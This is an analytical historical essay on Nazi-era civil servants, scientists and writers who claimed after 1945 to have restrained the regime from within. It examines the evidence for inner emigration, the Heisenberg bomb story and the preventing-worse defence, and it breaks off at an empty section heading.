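# Officials who served authoritarian regimes and said they restrained them from within

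## The officials, the regimes and the courts that judged them

Officials who served authoritarian governments have often said afterwards that they stayed in office to prevent worse, or that they opposed the regime in private while serving it. The best documented examples come from Nazi Germany, because its defeat in 1945 opened the ministries' files and brought many senior officials before courts. Diplomats, judges, doctors, ministers and army officers made versions of this argument, as did civil servants in the German-occupied Netherlands and Denmark. People have made related arguments about the economists who worked for Franco in Spain, for Pinochet in Chile and for the Russian government during its war on Ukraine.

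The central form of the claim is the preventing-worse defence, which holds that an official stayed in a harmful post because leaving would have led to greater harm. It compares what the official did with what their probable replacement would have done, which nobody can observe. Before judging the defence, one needs to know how these officials came to work for the regime. Most of the German ones already had their jobs when Hitler came to power.

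### How the civil service passed into Nazi hands

Hitler became chancellor at the head of a coalition on 30 January 1933 and inherited about 1.5 million civil servants. Over the next six months his government brought state and society under Nazi Party control through a policy called *Gleichschaltung*, or coordination. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Gleichschaltung* sets out the order of events. After an arsonist burned the parliament building, a decree of 28 February suspended civil rights. The Enabling Act of 24 March let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution. Two further laws put the federal states under governors who answered to Berlin. The civil service law followed on 7 April, and on 14 July the Nazis became the only legal party.

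The April law was reassuringly named the *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (translated in German History in Documents and Images). Section 1 allowed dismissal "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law". Section 3 retired officials "of non-Aryan descent", which meant Jews and people with a Jewish parent or grandparent. Section 4 covered anyone whose political past gave no guarantee of unreserved support for the "national state". Section 6 let ministries retire people just to shrink the administration, and section 7 ruled out any appeal. Parts of the law predated Hitler's government. O'Byrne (2018) notes in *Perpetrators?* that officials had prepared the first drafts under the Weimar Republic, the democracy that governed Germany from 1919, and that Franz Schlegelberger, state secretary (the top permanent official) at the justice ministry, helped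 to revive them.

The law also contains an early case of softening. President Paul von Hindenburg wrote to Hitler on 4 April to object to the dismissal of Jewish war veterans. In his reply, printed in Facing History & Ourselves' *"Restoring" Germany's Civil Service*, Hitler promised to "do justice to your noble feelings as far as is possible". The final text exempted Jews who had been in state service since August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. The regime revoked the exemptions after Hindenburg died in August 1934. The concession delayed dismissal for some officials and met the president's objection, while the law's other clauses went into force unchanged.

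Most officials kept their posts. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* gives figures for the administration of justice in Prussia, the largest German state. Of 6,560 judges, prosecutors and ministry officials, 420, or about 6 per cent, lost their positions: 128 as Jews, 100 as politically unreliable under section 4, and 192 under section 6, on simplifying the administration. Some of the 192 may also have been political cases, since ministries sometimes used section 6 to spare a colleague the pension cut that came with section 4. The labour ministry also dismissed its Jewish staff, along with many Social Democrats, Communists and trade unionists, and pushed women out of leading positions. Yet *Bureaucracy, Work and Violence*, Nützenadel's introduction to a historians' commission's study of the ministry, reports that its leadership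 barely changed and that Nazi Party members made up well below 20 per cent of its staff until 1938.

Most of the people who stayed were therefore not long-standing Nazis. *The Role of Civil Servants*, by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, describes them as conservative, nationalistic and authoritarian in outlook, ready to treat the new government as legitimate and to obey its laws. As part of their ordinary office work, they drafted the definition of who counted as a Jew, the ban on marriages between Jews and other Germans, the special taxes and the rules for confiscating deported people's property. When a former official told a court that he had never been a convinced Nazi, he was often telling the truth, but this did little to distinguish him from the colleagues who had written the persecution into law.

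The Weimar Republic had required officials to swear loyalty to the constitution. From 20 August 1934 they swore instead to be "true and obedient" to Adolf Hitler by name, in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's translation, though the new oath kept the earlier promise to observe the law.

### O'Byrne's argument: they had done it before

Historians use "self-coordination" (*Selbstgleichschaltung*) to describe how people and institutions adapted to the Nazi regime without waiting for orders. Most recent histories of German ministries attribute it to the officials' politics, since they were either Nazis or conservatives who shared enough of the Nazis' aims. O'Byrne (2022), in *'Self-Coordination' and Its Origins*, objects that many of the same people had adapted in the same way to the Weimar Republic fifteen years earlier, even though they disliked it.

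Schlegelberger's conduct in March 1933 is O'Byrne's leading example. About a week after the parliament fire, Hitler told the cabinet that he wanted the arsonist, Marinus van der Lubbe, executed. German law punished arson only with prison, so the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, proposed a retroactive death penalty. Schlegelberger protested to Hitler directly. He cited the principle that the state may impose only penalties that were in law at the time of the act, and said the proposal was beneath a civilised nation. On 21 March he presented a decree punishing statements that harmed the government's reputation, and another setting up special courts for political offences. On 24 March he himself brought the cabinet the draft that made van der Lubbe's execution lawful. Van der Lubbe was executed in January 1934.

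Johannes Krohn, a senior official in the labour ministry, also protested at first and then cooperated. In February he refused Hitler's demand to scrap a charge on medicines for insured patients. In March he presented a law to purge the regime's left-wing enemies from elected factory works councils. Nazi gangs were already throwing council members into the street, and Krohn wanted the state, in practice his ministry, to carry out the purge in an orderly way. O'Byrne declines to call either man's early protest resistance or even opposition. Ministries and new governments were getting used to each other, which caused some friction.

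In October 1918, as Germany was losing the First World War, the same thing happened in the opposite political direction. Theodor Lewald, a senior official at the Reich office of the interior, had hoped to keep the essentials of the imperial constitution. But on 25 October he and his staff wrote, in one day, the amendments that made the Kaiser's government answerable to parliament and put the army under civilian control. A few weeks later, with the Kaiser gone, Lewald was working on drafts of the republican constitution.

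O'Byrne explains both episodes using the sociology of organisations. A ministry survives by carrying out the tasks its current rulers set. It keeps officials working on those tasks with salary, rank and prestige, so their beliefs hardly matter. Officials also had their own positions to protect, in 1918 against plans to democratise the civil service and in 1933 against party offices that were taking over ministerial work.

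Two changes of regime are a small sample, and one episode that O'Byrne cites can also count against the argument. In March 1920 right-wing putschists seized Berlin, promising to restore the kind of authoritarian government that most senior officials are supposed to have wanted. The officials refused to work for them and the coup collapsed. O'Byrne reasonably takes this as evidence that ideology did not drive their conduct, but it also shows that the ministries could refuse to serve a new government when they chose. For men like Krohn, 1933 was different because Hitler had come to power legally. Krohn said after the war that the change of January 1933 resembled "the numerous changes of government I had experienced directly as a civil servant".

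If O'Byrne is broadly right, staying in office in 1933 needs no special explanation and is not evidence of either Nazi conviction or secret opposition. An official who told a court in 1948 that he had stayed to restrain the regime was giving a reason for something he would probably have done anyway. It was up to him to show that this reason had influenced him at the time.

### Three claims that need different evidence

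Defendants tended to conflate three claims that have little logical connection. "I took no inner part" is about a state of mind, "I made it less bad" is about effects on policy, and "I was working to bring it down" is about a plan.

Inner emigration means staying in a dictatorship while claiming to have withdrawn from it in mind and conviction. Proving it requires diaries or letters from before the war was lost, or the word of people the official trusted at the time. Such papers are scarce for ministry officials, and statements made after 1945 are worth much less because everyone then had a motive to make them. It is also unclear how much the claim would excuse if proved. Friedrich-Wilhelm Kritzinger, a senior official in the Reich Chancellery, appears to have been disgusted by German conduct in occupied Poland. Yet from 1940 he also headed the Chancellery's office for Jewish affairs, and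 in January 1942 he attended the Wannsee conference on the "Final Solution". O'Byrne argues that motives are irrelevant to deciding who was a perpetrator, since the system needed only compliance. That is a historian's test of participation, and people judging an official morally, or a judge fixing his sentence, may still give some weight to what he thought.

Some officials claim mitigation, meaning that they made a harmful policy less harmful while helping to carry it out. The office file is the evidence that counts for this claim, and the diary is nearly useless. Testing the claim requires the draft from before the official touched it, the change he made, the measure that resulted, and some reason to think that a replacement would not have made the same change. Whatever he made worse must then be weighed against what he improved, as Schlegelberger's work on the 1941 decree on criminal justice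 for Poles and Jews in the annexed eastern territories shows. He kept out corporal punishment, which Martin Bormann, the head of the party chancellery, had demanded. But he also completed the final draft, adding that Poles and Jews had no right to legal representation. A month later Schlegelberger, who had once lectured Hitler about retroactive punishment, signed an order applying the decree to cases heard before it existed.

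Some objections that look like mitigation in the files served other purposes. In 1941 the interior ministry proposed to make all Jews in Germany stateless. Kritzinger agreed in principle but foresaw legal complications, and argued that Jews should lose their citizenship only on crossing the border. The final decree followed his wishes, which changed when deported people lost their rights and property but did nothing to stop the deportations. In 1938 Krohn's office pleaded for Jewish war veterans to be allowed to go on practising law. Krohn, who had been badly wounded in the First World War, may well have meant it, but his ministry was also defending its role in the care of disabled veterans against a Nazi rival.

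Help for individuals should be counted separately from restraint on policy. Schlegelberger and Kritzinger both protected Curt Joël, their former chief at the justice ministry, whom the racial laws classed as a Jew. They and other colleagues secured him a German's clothing card, full rations and a decent hospital, and kept him and his family from deportation. Many defendants told the courts similar stories as evidence of "resistance". Unusually, the Joël family confirmed these two men's accounts. But Schlegelberger was removing Jews as a group from the legal profession in the same years that he was shielding Jewish friends from the consequences, and his help for them did not soften the policy.

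An official who claims subversion from office says he used his post to sabotage the regime or try to overthrow it. The best evidence is an act with no loyal explanation, such as planning a coup, passing a warning to a foreign government or obtaining explosives for an assassin. Surviving fellow conspirators can confirm such an act, as can the regime's own police files. Obedient memoranda prove nothing either way, because a conspirator has to look loyal and so leaves the same paperwork as an official who never conspired. Courts and historians therefore have good reason to demand confirmation from outside the official's own account.

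### Who did the judging

The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, with judges from the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, tried the main surviving German leaders between November 1945 and October 1946. Its charter ruled out superior orders as a defence, though orders could reduce a sentence. American judges then held twelve further trials there, including one of jurists and one of doctors. The Ministries Case, against the diplomat Ernst von Weizsäcker and twenty others, bears most directly on ministry officials. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #11*, it opened on 6 January 1948 and ended in April 1949, when the judges acquitted two defendants and convicted the rest on at least one charge. They sentenced one of those convicted to time served and the others to between 4 and 25 years. In January 1951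 the American High Commissioner reduced eight of the sentences.

Many senior officials never faced a criminal court. Labour ministry officials blamed the wartime forced labour programme on Fritz Sauckel, Hitler's commissioner for labour, whom the International Military Tribunal had already convicted. Several appeared at Nuremberg as witnesses and experts and used the occasion to clear themselves. Nützenadel adds that the Allies were by then in a hurry to finish the trials, so the lack of a verdict in such cases does not count in the official's favour.

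German courts also tried other defendants, including doctors involved in the killing of asylum patients. Some pleaded a collision of duties, meaning that every available act would have broken a serious duty. Millions of Germans also went through denazification, in which panels screened them and could impose penalties ranging from fines and exclusion from office to, for the worst offenders, up to ten years in a labour camp. The regime's own courts had tried the conspirators earlier.

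Historians were the last to judge these officials. They can examine whether an official's claim was true even after an acquittal, which may mean only that the prosecution failed to prove a charge. But they were slow to move beyond the officials' own account. In 1941 the émigré lawyer Ernst Fraenkel had described Nazi Germany as a "dual state", in which a legal order survived alongside arbitrary rule. After the war leading officials were glad to place their ministries in the lawful part, and Nützenadel credits the historian Jane Caplan with pointing out in 1978 how well this description served to exonerate them. Later research on the labour administration found that its staff had worked inside the Jewish ghettos of occupied eastern Europe, deciding who was fit for work. Some of them tried to save people, which shows that the others had a choice.

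| Figure | Post | Claim | Judged by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Reichsbank president, 1933–39; economics minister, 1934–37 | Tried to slow rearmament, then turned to the opposition | International Military Tribunal; denazification panels | Acquittal, 1946; eight years in a labour camp, 1947; release on appeal, 1948 |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister, 1942–45 | A technician outside politics who obstructed Hitler's demolition orders in 1945 | International Military Tribunal | Conviction, 1946; 20 years, served in full |
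| Franz Schlegelberger | State secretary, justice ministry, to 1942; acting minister, 1941–42 | Stayed because a worse man would have followed | American tribunal (trial of jurists) | Life sentence, 1947; early release on health grounds |
| Ernst von Weizsäcker | State secretary, Foreign Office, 1938–43 | Stayed to preserve peace and help the opposition | American tribunal (Ministries Case) | Conviction, 1949; seven years, cut to five; release in 1950 |
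| Wilhelm Stuckart | State secretary, interior ministry, 1935–45 | Softened measures against people of part-Jewish descent | American tribunal (Ministries Case) | Conviction, 1949; time served |
| Bernhard Lösener | Desk officer for racial law, interior ministry, 1933–43 | Narrowed the legal definition of a Jew | Historians | No criminal trial; his effect remains in dispute |
| Helmuth James von Moltke | Legal adviser in military intelligence, 1939–44 | Softened the treatment of prisoners and hostages; planned for a Germany after Hitler | People's Court, the Nazi tribunal for political crimes | Execution, January 1945 |
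| Wilhelm Canaris | Head of military intelligence, 1935–44 | Sheltered conspirators in his service (a claim others made for him) | SS summary court | Execution, April 1945 |

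## Inner emigration among writers and scientists, and whether an official can claim it

"Inner emigration" began as a writers' phrase. Thomas Mann, the Nobel Prize-winning novelist who had left Germany in 1933, used it in his diary that November. Frank Thiess, a novelist who had stayed, used it in a letter of 1 December 1934, which Bannasch quotes in *Literatur der Inneren Emigration*. He was writing to Hans Hinkel, an official of the Reich Chamber of Culture, which licensed everyone working in the arts. Two of Thiess's novels had been burned in the Nazi book burnings. He told Hinkel that he had turned down a chance to emigrate because a German writer needed German soil, and that the authorities were now pushing him into an inner emigration, which he thought was harder than leaving. But he went on publishing and had his greatest success in 1936, with a novel about a naval war. After 1945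 he misdated the letter to 1933.

Exiles at first used the phrase with sympathy. Donahue, in *"Coming to Terms" with the German Past*, recalls a 1935 writers' congress in Paris where a masked man appeared as the emissary of an antifascist underground in Germany. Ten years later the phrase had become an accusation, mostly because of Thiess.

### The quarrel of 1945

In August 1945 Walter von Molo, a former head of the literature section of the Prussian Academy of Arts, published an open letter asking Mann to come home. He wrote that Germany had gradually turned into one great concentration camp, and that its people had, at heart, nothing in common with the crimes. *Criticism, Complaint, and Controversy*, an essay on the dispute, points out that Molo himself was one of at least 88 writers who publicly pledged loyalty to Hitler in October 1933. On 18 August Thiess joined in with a newspaper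 article called "Inner Emigration".

Thiess's one good argument was that most Germans could not leave, because they lacked the money or because the regime would have punished the relatives they left behind. But by his own account, he had been free to go. He argued that staying had given him more knowledge and experience than he would have gained by watching the German tragedy "from the box and rear stall seats of abroad", as translated in the German Exile Archive's *Exile Debates*. He thought it had been harder to keep one's character in Germany than to send the Germans messages from overseas. He ended by warning that exiles who waited too long might no longer understand their mother's language.

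The charge that exiles were mere spectators was not new. In May 1933 the poet Gottfried Benn, who then hoped to win favour with the Nazis, told Mann's exiled son Klaus that one could discuss German affairs only with people who had lived through them inside Germany. Benn defended the new regime with the argument that Thiess later used to claim distance from it.

Mann's reply to Molo appeared on 28 September in *Aufbau*, an émigré paper in New York, according to *Die ‚Große Kontroverse‘ wiedergelesen* (Weinberg, 2020). Donahue treats it as a response to Thiess's provocation, but Bannasch holds that Mann had not yet seen Thiess's article. Mann described the passport troubles and homelessness of exile, and granted that those who stayed had later gone through much worse. He objected to the idea that anyone could have made "culture" in Germany while the crimes went on around them, which he saw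 as decorating the crime. His example was *Fidelio*, Beethoven's opera about the rescue of a political prisoner, which German opera houses had kept performing to a high standard for cultivated audiences. He thought it a scandal that the regime had felt no need to ban it.

Mann then wrote, in Donahue's translation, that books printed in Germany between 1933 and 1945 were "less than worthless", that "a stench of blood and criminality" clung to them, and that they ought to be pulped. German readers did not forgive him for these remarks. Taken literally, they also condemned two volumes of his own, since German publishers had been able to bring out his work until 1936. He later regretted what he had written.

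In a less famous passage of the letter, which matters more for officials, Mann imagined that Germany's doctors, musicians, teachers, writers and artists had risen together, declared a general strike and left the country. He thought this would have made an impression at home and abroad, and that some things might have turned out differently. An unknown woman wrote back to ask how people without fame or money were supposed to leave when even he had had trouble with passports, and whether he would have spoken up knowing what would follow. In 1948 the writer Alfred Andersch called it absurd to say that these authors had propped up the system merely by staying. He argued that they had hollowed it out in a long guerrilla war with official propaganda. Neither Mann nor Andersch had much evidence about what readers had taken from the books.

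Mann never denied that inner emigration could exist. In *Doctor Faustus* (1947) he invented a convincing case, the narrator Serenus Zeitblom, a teacher of Latin and Greek who cannot reconcile his beliefs with Nazi rule. Mann's model inner emigrant resigns his post early and lives in fear that his Nazi sons will denounce him.

### The scholarly defence of the writers

*Schriftsteller und Widerstand* (Kroll and von Voss, 2012) describes how scholars praised these writers uncritically in the 1950s and early 1960s, then condemned them wholesale from the 1970s, when critics argued that writers who had supposedly kept their distance from the regime had in fact stabilised it. Since about 1990 most researchers have judged each case separately. The best argument in the writers' favour is that the regime evidently did not regard their books as harmless. *Nonconformist Writing in Nazi Germany* (2015)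 points out that Nazi critics attacked many of them for failing to adopt the regime's values, and that the authorities arrested, imprisoned or banned some of them. The same study adds that knowing more about a case can also confirm doubts about it.

Ernst Wiechert's case supports both halves of that judgement. According to the Buchenwald Memorial's *Ernst Wiechert*, he retired from teaching a few weeks after the Nazis took power, criticised their cultural policy in a Munich lecture in 1935, and protested in 1938 against the arrest of the Protestant pastor Martin Niemöller. The police arrested him that May and sent him to the Buchenwald concentration camp in July. He was released after three months with a personal warning from Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. A year later he published a novel that sold very well. *Ernst Wiechert, the Principled Conservative* (2021) notes that many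 have nonetheless questioned his opposition because of this continued success and his early nationalism.

The texts alone rarely settle such doubts. Some scholars treat Ernst Jünger's novel *On the Marble Cliffs* (1939) as the standard example of inner emigration, while others exclude it from the category. Jochen Klepper's hymn about the passing of night sounds like ordinary Christian consolation, but he had to submit it to the office of the Nazi ideologist Alfred Rosenberg, whose readers took it as a protest against a darkened world that only God, and no earthly leader, could light. The office's surviving papers and Klepper's diary show the risk he ran. He killed himself in December 1942, together with his Jewish wife and his stepdaughter.

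Bannasch also objects that "emigration" suggests a choice. A writer needed proof of "Aryan" descent to join the chamber and publish, so Jewish writers never had the option of keeping a public career while privately distancing themselves from the regime. One of them was the poet Gertrud Kolmar, whom the Nazis murdered, probably at Auschwitz in 1943. The same was true of the civil service after April 1933, so anyone who could later claim to have served with inner reservations had first passed the regime's test of ancestry.

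### Withholding support and supplying it

Hannah Arendt, the German-Jewish political theorist, was scathing about officials who borrowed the writers' phrase "inner emigration". In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt (1963) noted that even people who had held high positions claimed after the war that they had always been "inwardly opposed". Whether or not they were telling the truth, she argued, their opposition had been the best-kept secret in a regime full of secrets. A well-known inner emigrant once told her that such people had to look more Nazi than ordinary Nazis to protect themselves.

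If officials who inwardly opposed the regime had to show extra zeal to avert suspicion, their excuse makes matters worse, because an official who drafted decrees zealously was more useful to the regime than an indifferent colleague. Arendt gives the extreme case of Otto Bradfisch, a former member of the SS killing squads, who presided over the shooting of at least 15,000 people and told a German court that he had been inwardly opposed to it.

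A writer, unlike an official, can deny a regime whatever prestige his work would bring it by not publishing. Albrecht Haushofer's sonnets and the diaries of the novelist Hermann Kasack were among the works that stayed unpublished until after the war. Writers who published gave the regime something, as Mann said, though how much is hard to measure. An official who stays in his post does the work it exists for every day. To withhold that work, he must resign, refuse a task or subvert the regime from office by deliberately doing his job badly.

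Arendt endorsed a test that the legal scholar Otto Kirchheimer proposed in 1961, under which the only measure of individual guilt was "withdrawal from significant participation in public life". The test is too blunt for guilt in general, since it would clear a man who retired because of a bad heart and condemn one who kept his post to plan a coup. It works much better as a test of inner emigration, because other people could have noticed such a withdrawal at the time.

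### Planck and Heisenberg

Physicists are harder to judge than desk officials because their subject was not political and they said their aim was to preserve it. But German professors were civil servants, and the state paid for much of their research.

Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, was 75 in 1933 and president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's leading research institutes. In an account published in 1947, he said he went to see Hitler in May 1933 to speak up for Fritz Haber, the Jewish chemist whose work had kept Germany supplied with explosives in the First World War. Hitler flew into a rage, and Planck left. The chemist Otto Hahn suggested a joint protest by professors. By Hahn's account, Planck replied that if thirty professors protested, 150 would declare for Hitler the next day because they wanted the jobs. The same objection applies directly to Mann's general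 strike. Planck's forecast may have been fair, but the men who might have joined such a protest never tested it.

Planck made one public gesture in January 1935, when he held a memorial meeting for Haber, who had died in exile, even though the education ministry had forbidden university staff to attend. The physicist Paul Ewald remembered that at the opening of an institute, Planck was visibly reluctant to give the Hitler salute. He raised his arm, let it drop, tried again, and finally completed the salute.

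Werner Heisenberg, who had founded quantum mechanics in 1925, was 31 and a professor in Leipzig when Hitler came to power. In his 1969 memoir, he recalled that he had considered resigning over the dismissal of Jewish colleagues, but that Max Planck had persuaded him to stay and prepare for the time after the catastrophe. But in June 1933 he wrote to his former teacher Max Born, whom the regime had just suspended for being Jewish, and passed on Planck's news that the government would do nothing further to harm science. He expected the ugly parts of the revolution to separate from the good in time. He was evidently trying to keep physics going in Germany, but he did not yet seem to be preparing for a catastrophe.

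In July 1937 the SS weekly *Das Schwarze Korps* called Heisenberg a "white Jew" for defending Einstein's physics. For a writer, such an attack would be good evidence of distance from the regime. Heisenberg asked Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to clear his name. Himmler did so a year later, and advised him to keep a scientist's results apart from the scientist's politics, which in practice meant teaching relativity without praising Einstein. David Cassidy's biography *Uncertainty* (1992) describes Heisenberg's later compromises. He turned down posts in America in 1939, joined the army's uranium project that autumn, took charge of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in 1942, and lectured in occupied countries on official trips.

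Modern physics survived in German universities, so the claim to have preserved it has some substance. But the physicists won the regime over largely by promising to be useful in the war. In January 1942 Carl Ramsauer, president of the German Physical Society, warned the education ministry that American physics had pulled ahead and that this endangered the war effort.

### The story of the withheld bomb

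After the war, some people made a much stronger claim, that German physicists had kept an atomic bomb from Hitler. Heisenberg himself usually said only that circumstances had spared them the decision whether to build one. The journalist Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) presented the physicists as having acted on conscience, and Thomas Powers's *Heisenberg's War* (1993) argued that Heisenberg had deliberately stopped the project.

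The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946 and secretly recorded them. The transcripts, released in 1992, are selections and mostly in English translation, but the scientists did not know they were being recorded, and Heisenberg laughed at the idea of hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, he at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. That evening he explained why he had thought such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, far too much. Within about a week he had worked out a much smaller and roughly correct figure. Powers took the speed of the correction as a sign that Heisenberg had known all along. It seems more likely that he had never done the calculation carefully, since he had no reason to mislead colleagues in private. An army report of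 February 1942 somewhat complicates this explanation, because it had given a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, but the source of that estimate remains uncertain.

The claim that the physicists held back out of conscience also appears in the transcripts, hours after the news. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and the son of the diplomat Ernst von Weizsäcker, suggested that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe this but was thankful they had not succeeded. Max von Laue, also a detainee, wrote in 1959 that the group had worked out this version over meals, led by Weizsäcker, and that he had heard nobody raise an ethical point.

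Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been Heisenberg's mentor, also disputed the story. Heisenberg visited him in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and later said that he had wanted to discuss whether physicists should work on atomic weapons at all. After reading Jungk's book, Bohr drafted several letters to Heisenberg but never sent them. The Niels Bohr Archive published them in 2002. Bohr remembered Heisenberg giving him the impression that "everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons" under Heisenberg's leadership. Bohr was writing some sixteen years after the meeting and may have misunderstood hints that Heisenberg dared not spell out, but his account does not support the claim that Heisenberg was holding back.

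The best explanation is Mark Walker's, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb could not affect the war, and left the work at laboratory scale. The scientists had hidden nothing important. In February 1942 Heisenberg told an audience of senior officials that uranium-235 would make an enormously powerful explosive and that a reactor could produce another. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked him in June what he needed, he requested very little. At Farm Hall he said that he and his colleagues would not have had the moral courage to ask for 120,000 men. Heisenberg did not press for a bomb, but he did not refuse to build one either, since nobody ordered him to.

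### What an outsider could have seen

A few scientists left clear evidence of their opposition. James Franck, a Jewish Nobel laureate in Göttingen, could have kept his chair under the exemption for war veterans. He resigned publicly in April 1933, and 42 colleagues signed a statement condemning him. Laue stayed in his job, but at a physics congress that September he compared the campaign against Einstein to the Church's treatment of Galileo, in front of people who could report him. He kept his professorship for another ten years and stayed out of the uranium project.

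Otto Krayer, a pharmacologist who was not Jewish, comes closest to the situation of an ordinary official. In June 1933 the Prussian education ministry offered him the Düsseldorf chair of a Jewish colleague it had removed. He wrote back that he considered the exclusion of Jewish scientists an injustice and could not take the post. The ministry barred him from German universities, and he made his career abroad, eventually at Harvard. His refusal did not get his colleague reinstated, but it left a dated record of a kind that most of the officials who later claimed inner emigration lacked.

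## The argument from preventing worse, premise by premise

Otto Krayer's refusal of the Düsseldorf chair left the post open to someone with fewer scruples. A defender of the officials who stayed could say that Krayer had looked after his own conscience and nobody else. Spelled out, the preventing-worse defence has six premises:

1. The policy will go ahead whether or not I take part.
2. If I leave, my replacement will be worse.
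3. From my post I can make the policy less harmful.
4. The help I give adds less harm than I remove.
5. I will keep my judgement, and leave when any of this stops being true.
6. I could not do more good outside.

The conclusion is that the official should stay. One false premise can defeat the argument, and officials who made it after 1945 usually defended only two or three of its six premises.

### "Somebody else would have done it"

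Premise 1 is usually true of a single official but false of officials as a group. Arendt built much of her case in the 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* on this difference. She argued that no ruler can accomplish anything without the help of others. In her view, children and slaves obey because they are helpless if they refuse, but an adult who carries out a government's orders is supporting it, and the ruler would be helpless without such people. She wanted former officials to be asked "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?"

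But each official can decide only whether to resign himself. The legal philosopher David Luban at first leaned towards Arendt's view but ended up rejecting it, partly for this reason. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), he concedes that the regime would collapse if everyone went home, but "very few will go home". An official who expects his colleagues to stay cannot expect his own resignation to bring about that collapse. Planck gave Hahn much the same answer about the professors. The forecast is partly self-fulfilling, since everyone who stays because he expects the others to stay helps make it true. Berlin officials did collectively refuse to work for the putschists in 1920, though they still had a lawful government to be loyal to.

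People often confuse premise 2 with a different excuse. Postwar defendants said that if they had not done it, somebody else could and would have. Arendt accepts this as a description of bureaucracy, which depends on being able to replace anyone. As a defence, it undermines the claim to have prevented worse, because an official who says anybody in his post would have acted as he did cannot also say his successor would have acted worse. Courts also asked defendants who called themselves cogs why they had become cogs or remained so.

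Luban questions whether the successor would be a fanatic in the case of Bernhard Lösener, the interior ministry's desk officer for racial law, whose superior was partly on his side and might well have picked another moderate. The best reply is that the official does not need to be sure, because a small chance of a very bad successor can matter more than a large chance of an ordinary one. Premise 2 then becomes an estimate of probabilities, and a fair estimate has to include successors whom officials rarely mentioned, such as a better man or a zealot too incompetent to get much done. Arendt thought that Hitler's government could not have survived without the civil servants' expert knowledge. If she was right, an incompetent fanatic might have done less damage than a reluctant official who knew how to draft a workable decree.

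### The effectiveness trap

The most useful account of how officials lose influence inside a government comes from a democracy. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the Vietnam War escalated. In *How Could Vietnam Happen*, Thomson (1968) described the "effectiveness" trap. An official's chief asset is his reputation for being effective, a mixture of training, style and connections. He protects it by keeping quiet on today's question so that people will listen to him on a later one. When the later question comes, he has the same reason to keep quiet. The trap also stops him from resigning, because he would lose even a marginal chance of preventing a few bad things.

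Some people did speak up, but Thomson thought their colleagues neutralised them by making them comfortable. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. As the war escalated, his colleagues periodically asked him to state his objections. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing, and the war kept escalating. The president reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

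The White House also gave its doubters public relations work, on the theory that they were best at soothing critics. A senior colleague of Thomson's who had misgivings about the war spent three quarters of his working days answering letters and receiving delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

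None of these men risked prison or death. They fell into the trap because they wanted access and good relations with colleagues. An official under a dictatorship also has fear to contend with, so he can hardly assume he will avoid the trap. An insider may object often and sincerely and still strengthen the policy, because his objections let everyone else believe it has survived a debate.

Thomson admits that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Some insiders, such as Helmuth James von Moltke, a lawyer in military intelligence, use their influence as soon as they have it. Luban would excuse only officials who keep resisting and have enough allies to achieve something. Anyone else who claims to reduce harm needs to show results within a reasonable time. Kroncke's *Legal Complicity in an Age of Resurgent Authoritarianism* (2025) traces how liberal lawyers,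 particularly American ones, justified working with authoritarian states such as China by the theory that economic development would inevitably bring democracy. Someone who relies on such a distant benefit can be wrong for decades without finding out.

### What the help adds

An official who gets a clause struck out of a decree can see that benefit more easily than the harm his presence does. People in an alarming situation check whether anyone else is alarmed, and Luban applies this to ministries. When a respected colleague keeps working as usual, the others conclude that nothing too outrageous is going on, and their calm reassures him in turn. Luban nevertheless judged that in his two cases, Lösener and Moltke, the concrete good far outweighed this kind of harm. That may be right, but nobody has a way to measure the harm.

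The official can also make the wrong comparison. Arendt observed that the murder of the Jews followed a very gradual series of measures, and that people accepted each one on the argument that refusing to cooperate would make things worse. She thought the regime deliberately used lesser evils to accustom officials and the public to accepting evil as such. An official who compares each draft only with a harsher one that was proposed can approve every step and be right each time about which draft was milder. But he needs to know what would have happened if he and others had not cooperated, and he cannot learn that from the harsher draft.

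Bilsky and Davidson (2021), in *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, make a broader version of this objection against Luban. They accept his question, whether a lawyer can do any good by staying, but think he should answer it by examining what legal work does for the regime as a whole rather than one person's allies, arguments and rescued lives. Many authoritarian governments need a compliant population and willing officials as well as force. Statutes and courts make such a government look rational and moral, and they create the impression that someone is protecting rights, which heads off opposition.

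In a speech in Posen, in occupied Poland, on 4 October 1943, Himmler said he had strictly ordered that the wealth of the Jews whom the SS had murdered go to the state, and that men who had kept some for themselves would be punished. He offered orderly bookkeeping as proof of decency during a genocide. Similarly, a lawyer who makes a persecuting law more precise may spare the people who fall outside its definitions, but also make the persecution of the people it covers look like ordinary administration.

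Bilsky and Davidson do not conclude that lawyers should always leave, because even harsh regimes often keep some remnant of legality that a lawyer can use to save people and to challenge the government. They think lawyers face a sharper dilemma than other officials because lawyers have more power both to do good and to strengthen the regime, and cannot easily judge in advance how much harm will follow.

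The obvious difficulty with their objection is again that officials can be replaced. If another qualified lawyer takes over the next morning, the regime looks as lawful as before. The objection is therefore weakest against an obscure desk officer, and much stronger against someone whose name or skill the government could not easily find elsewhere, or against a profession that decides collectively whether to cooperate.

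### Leaving later

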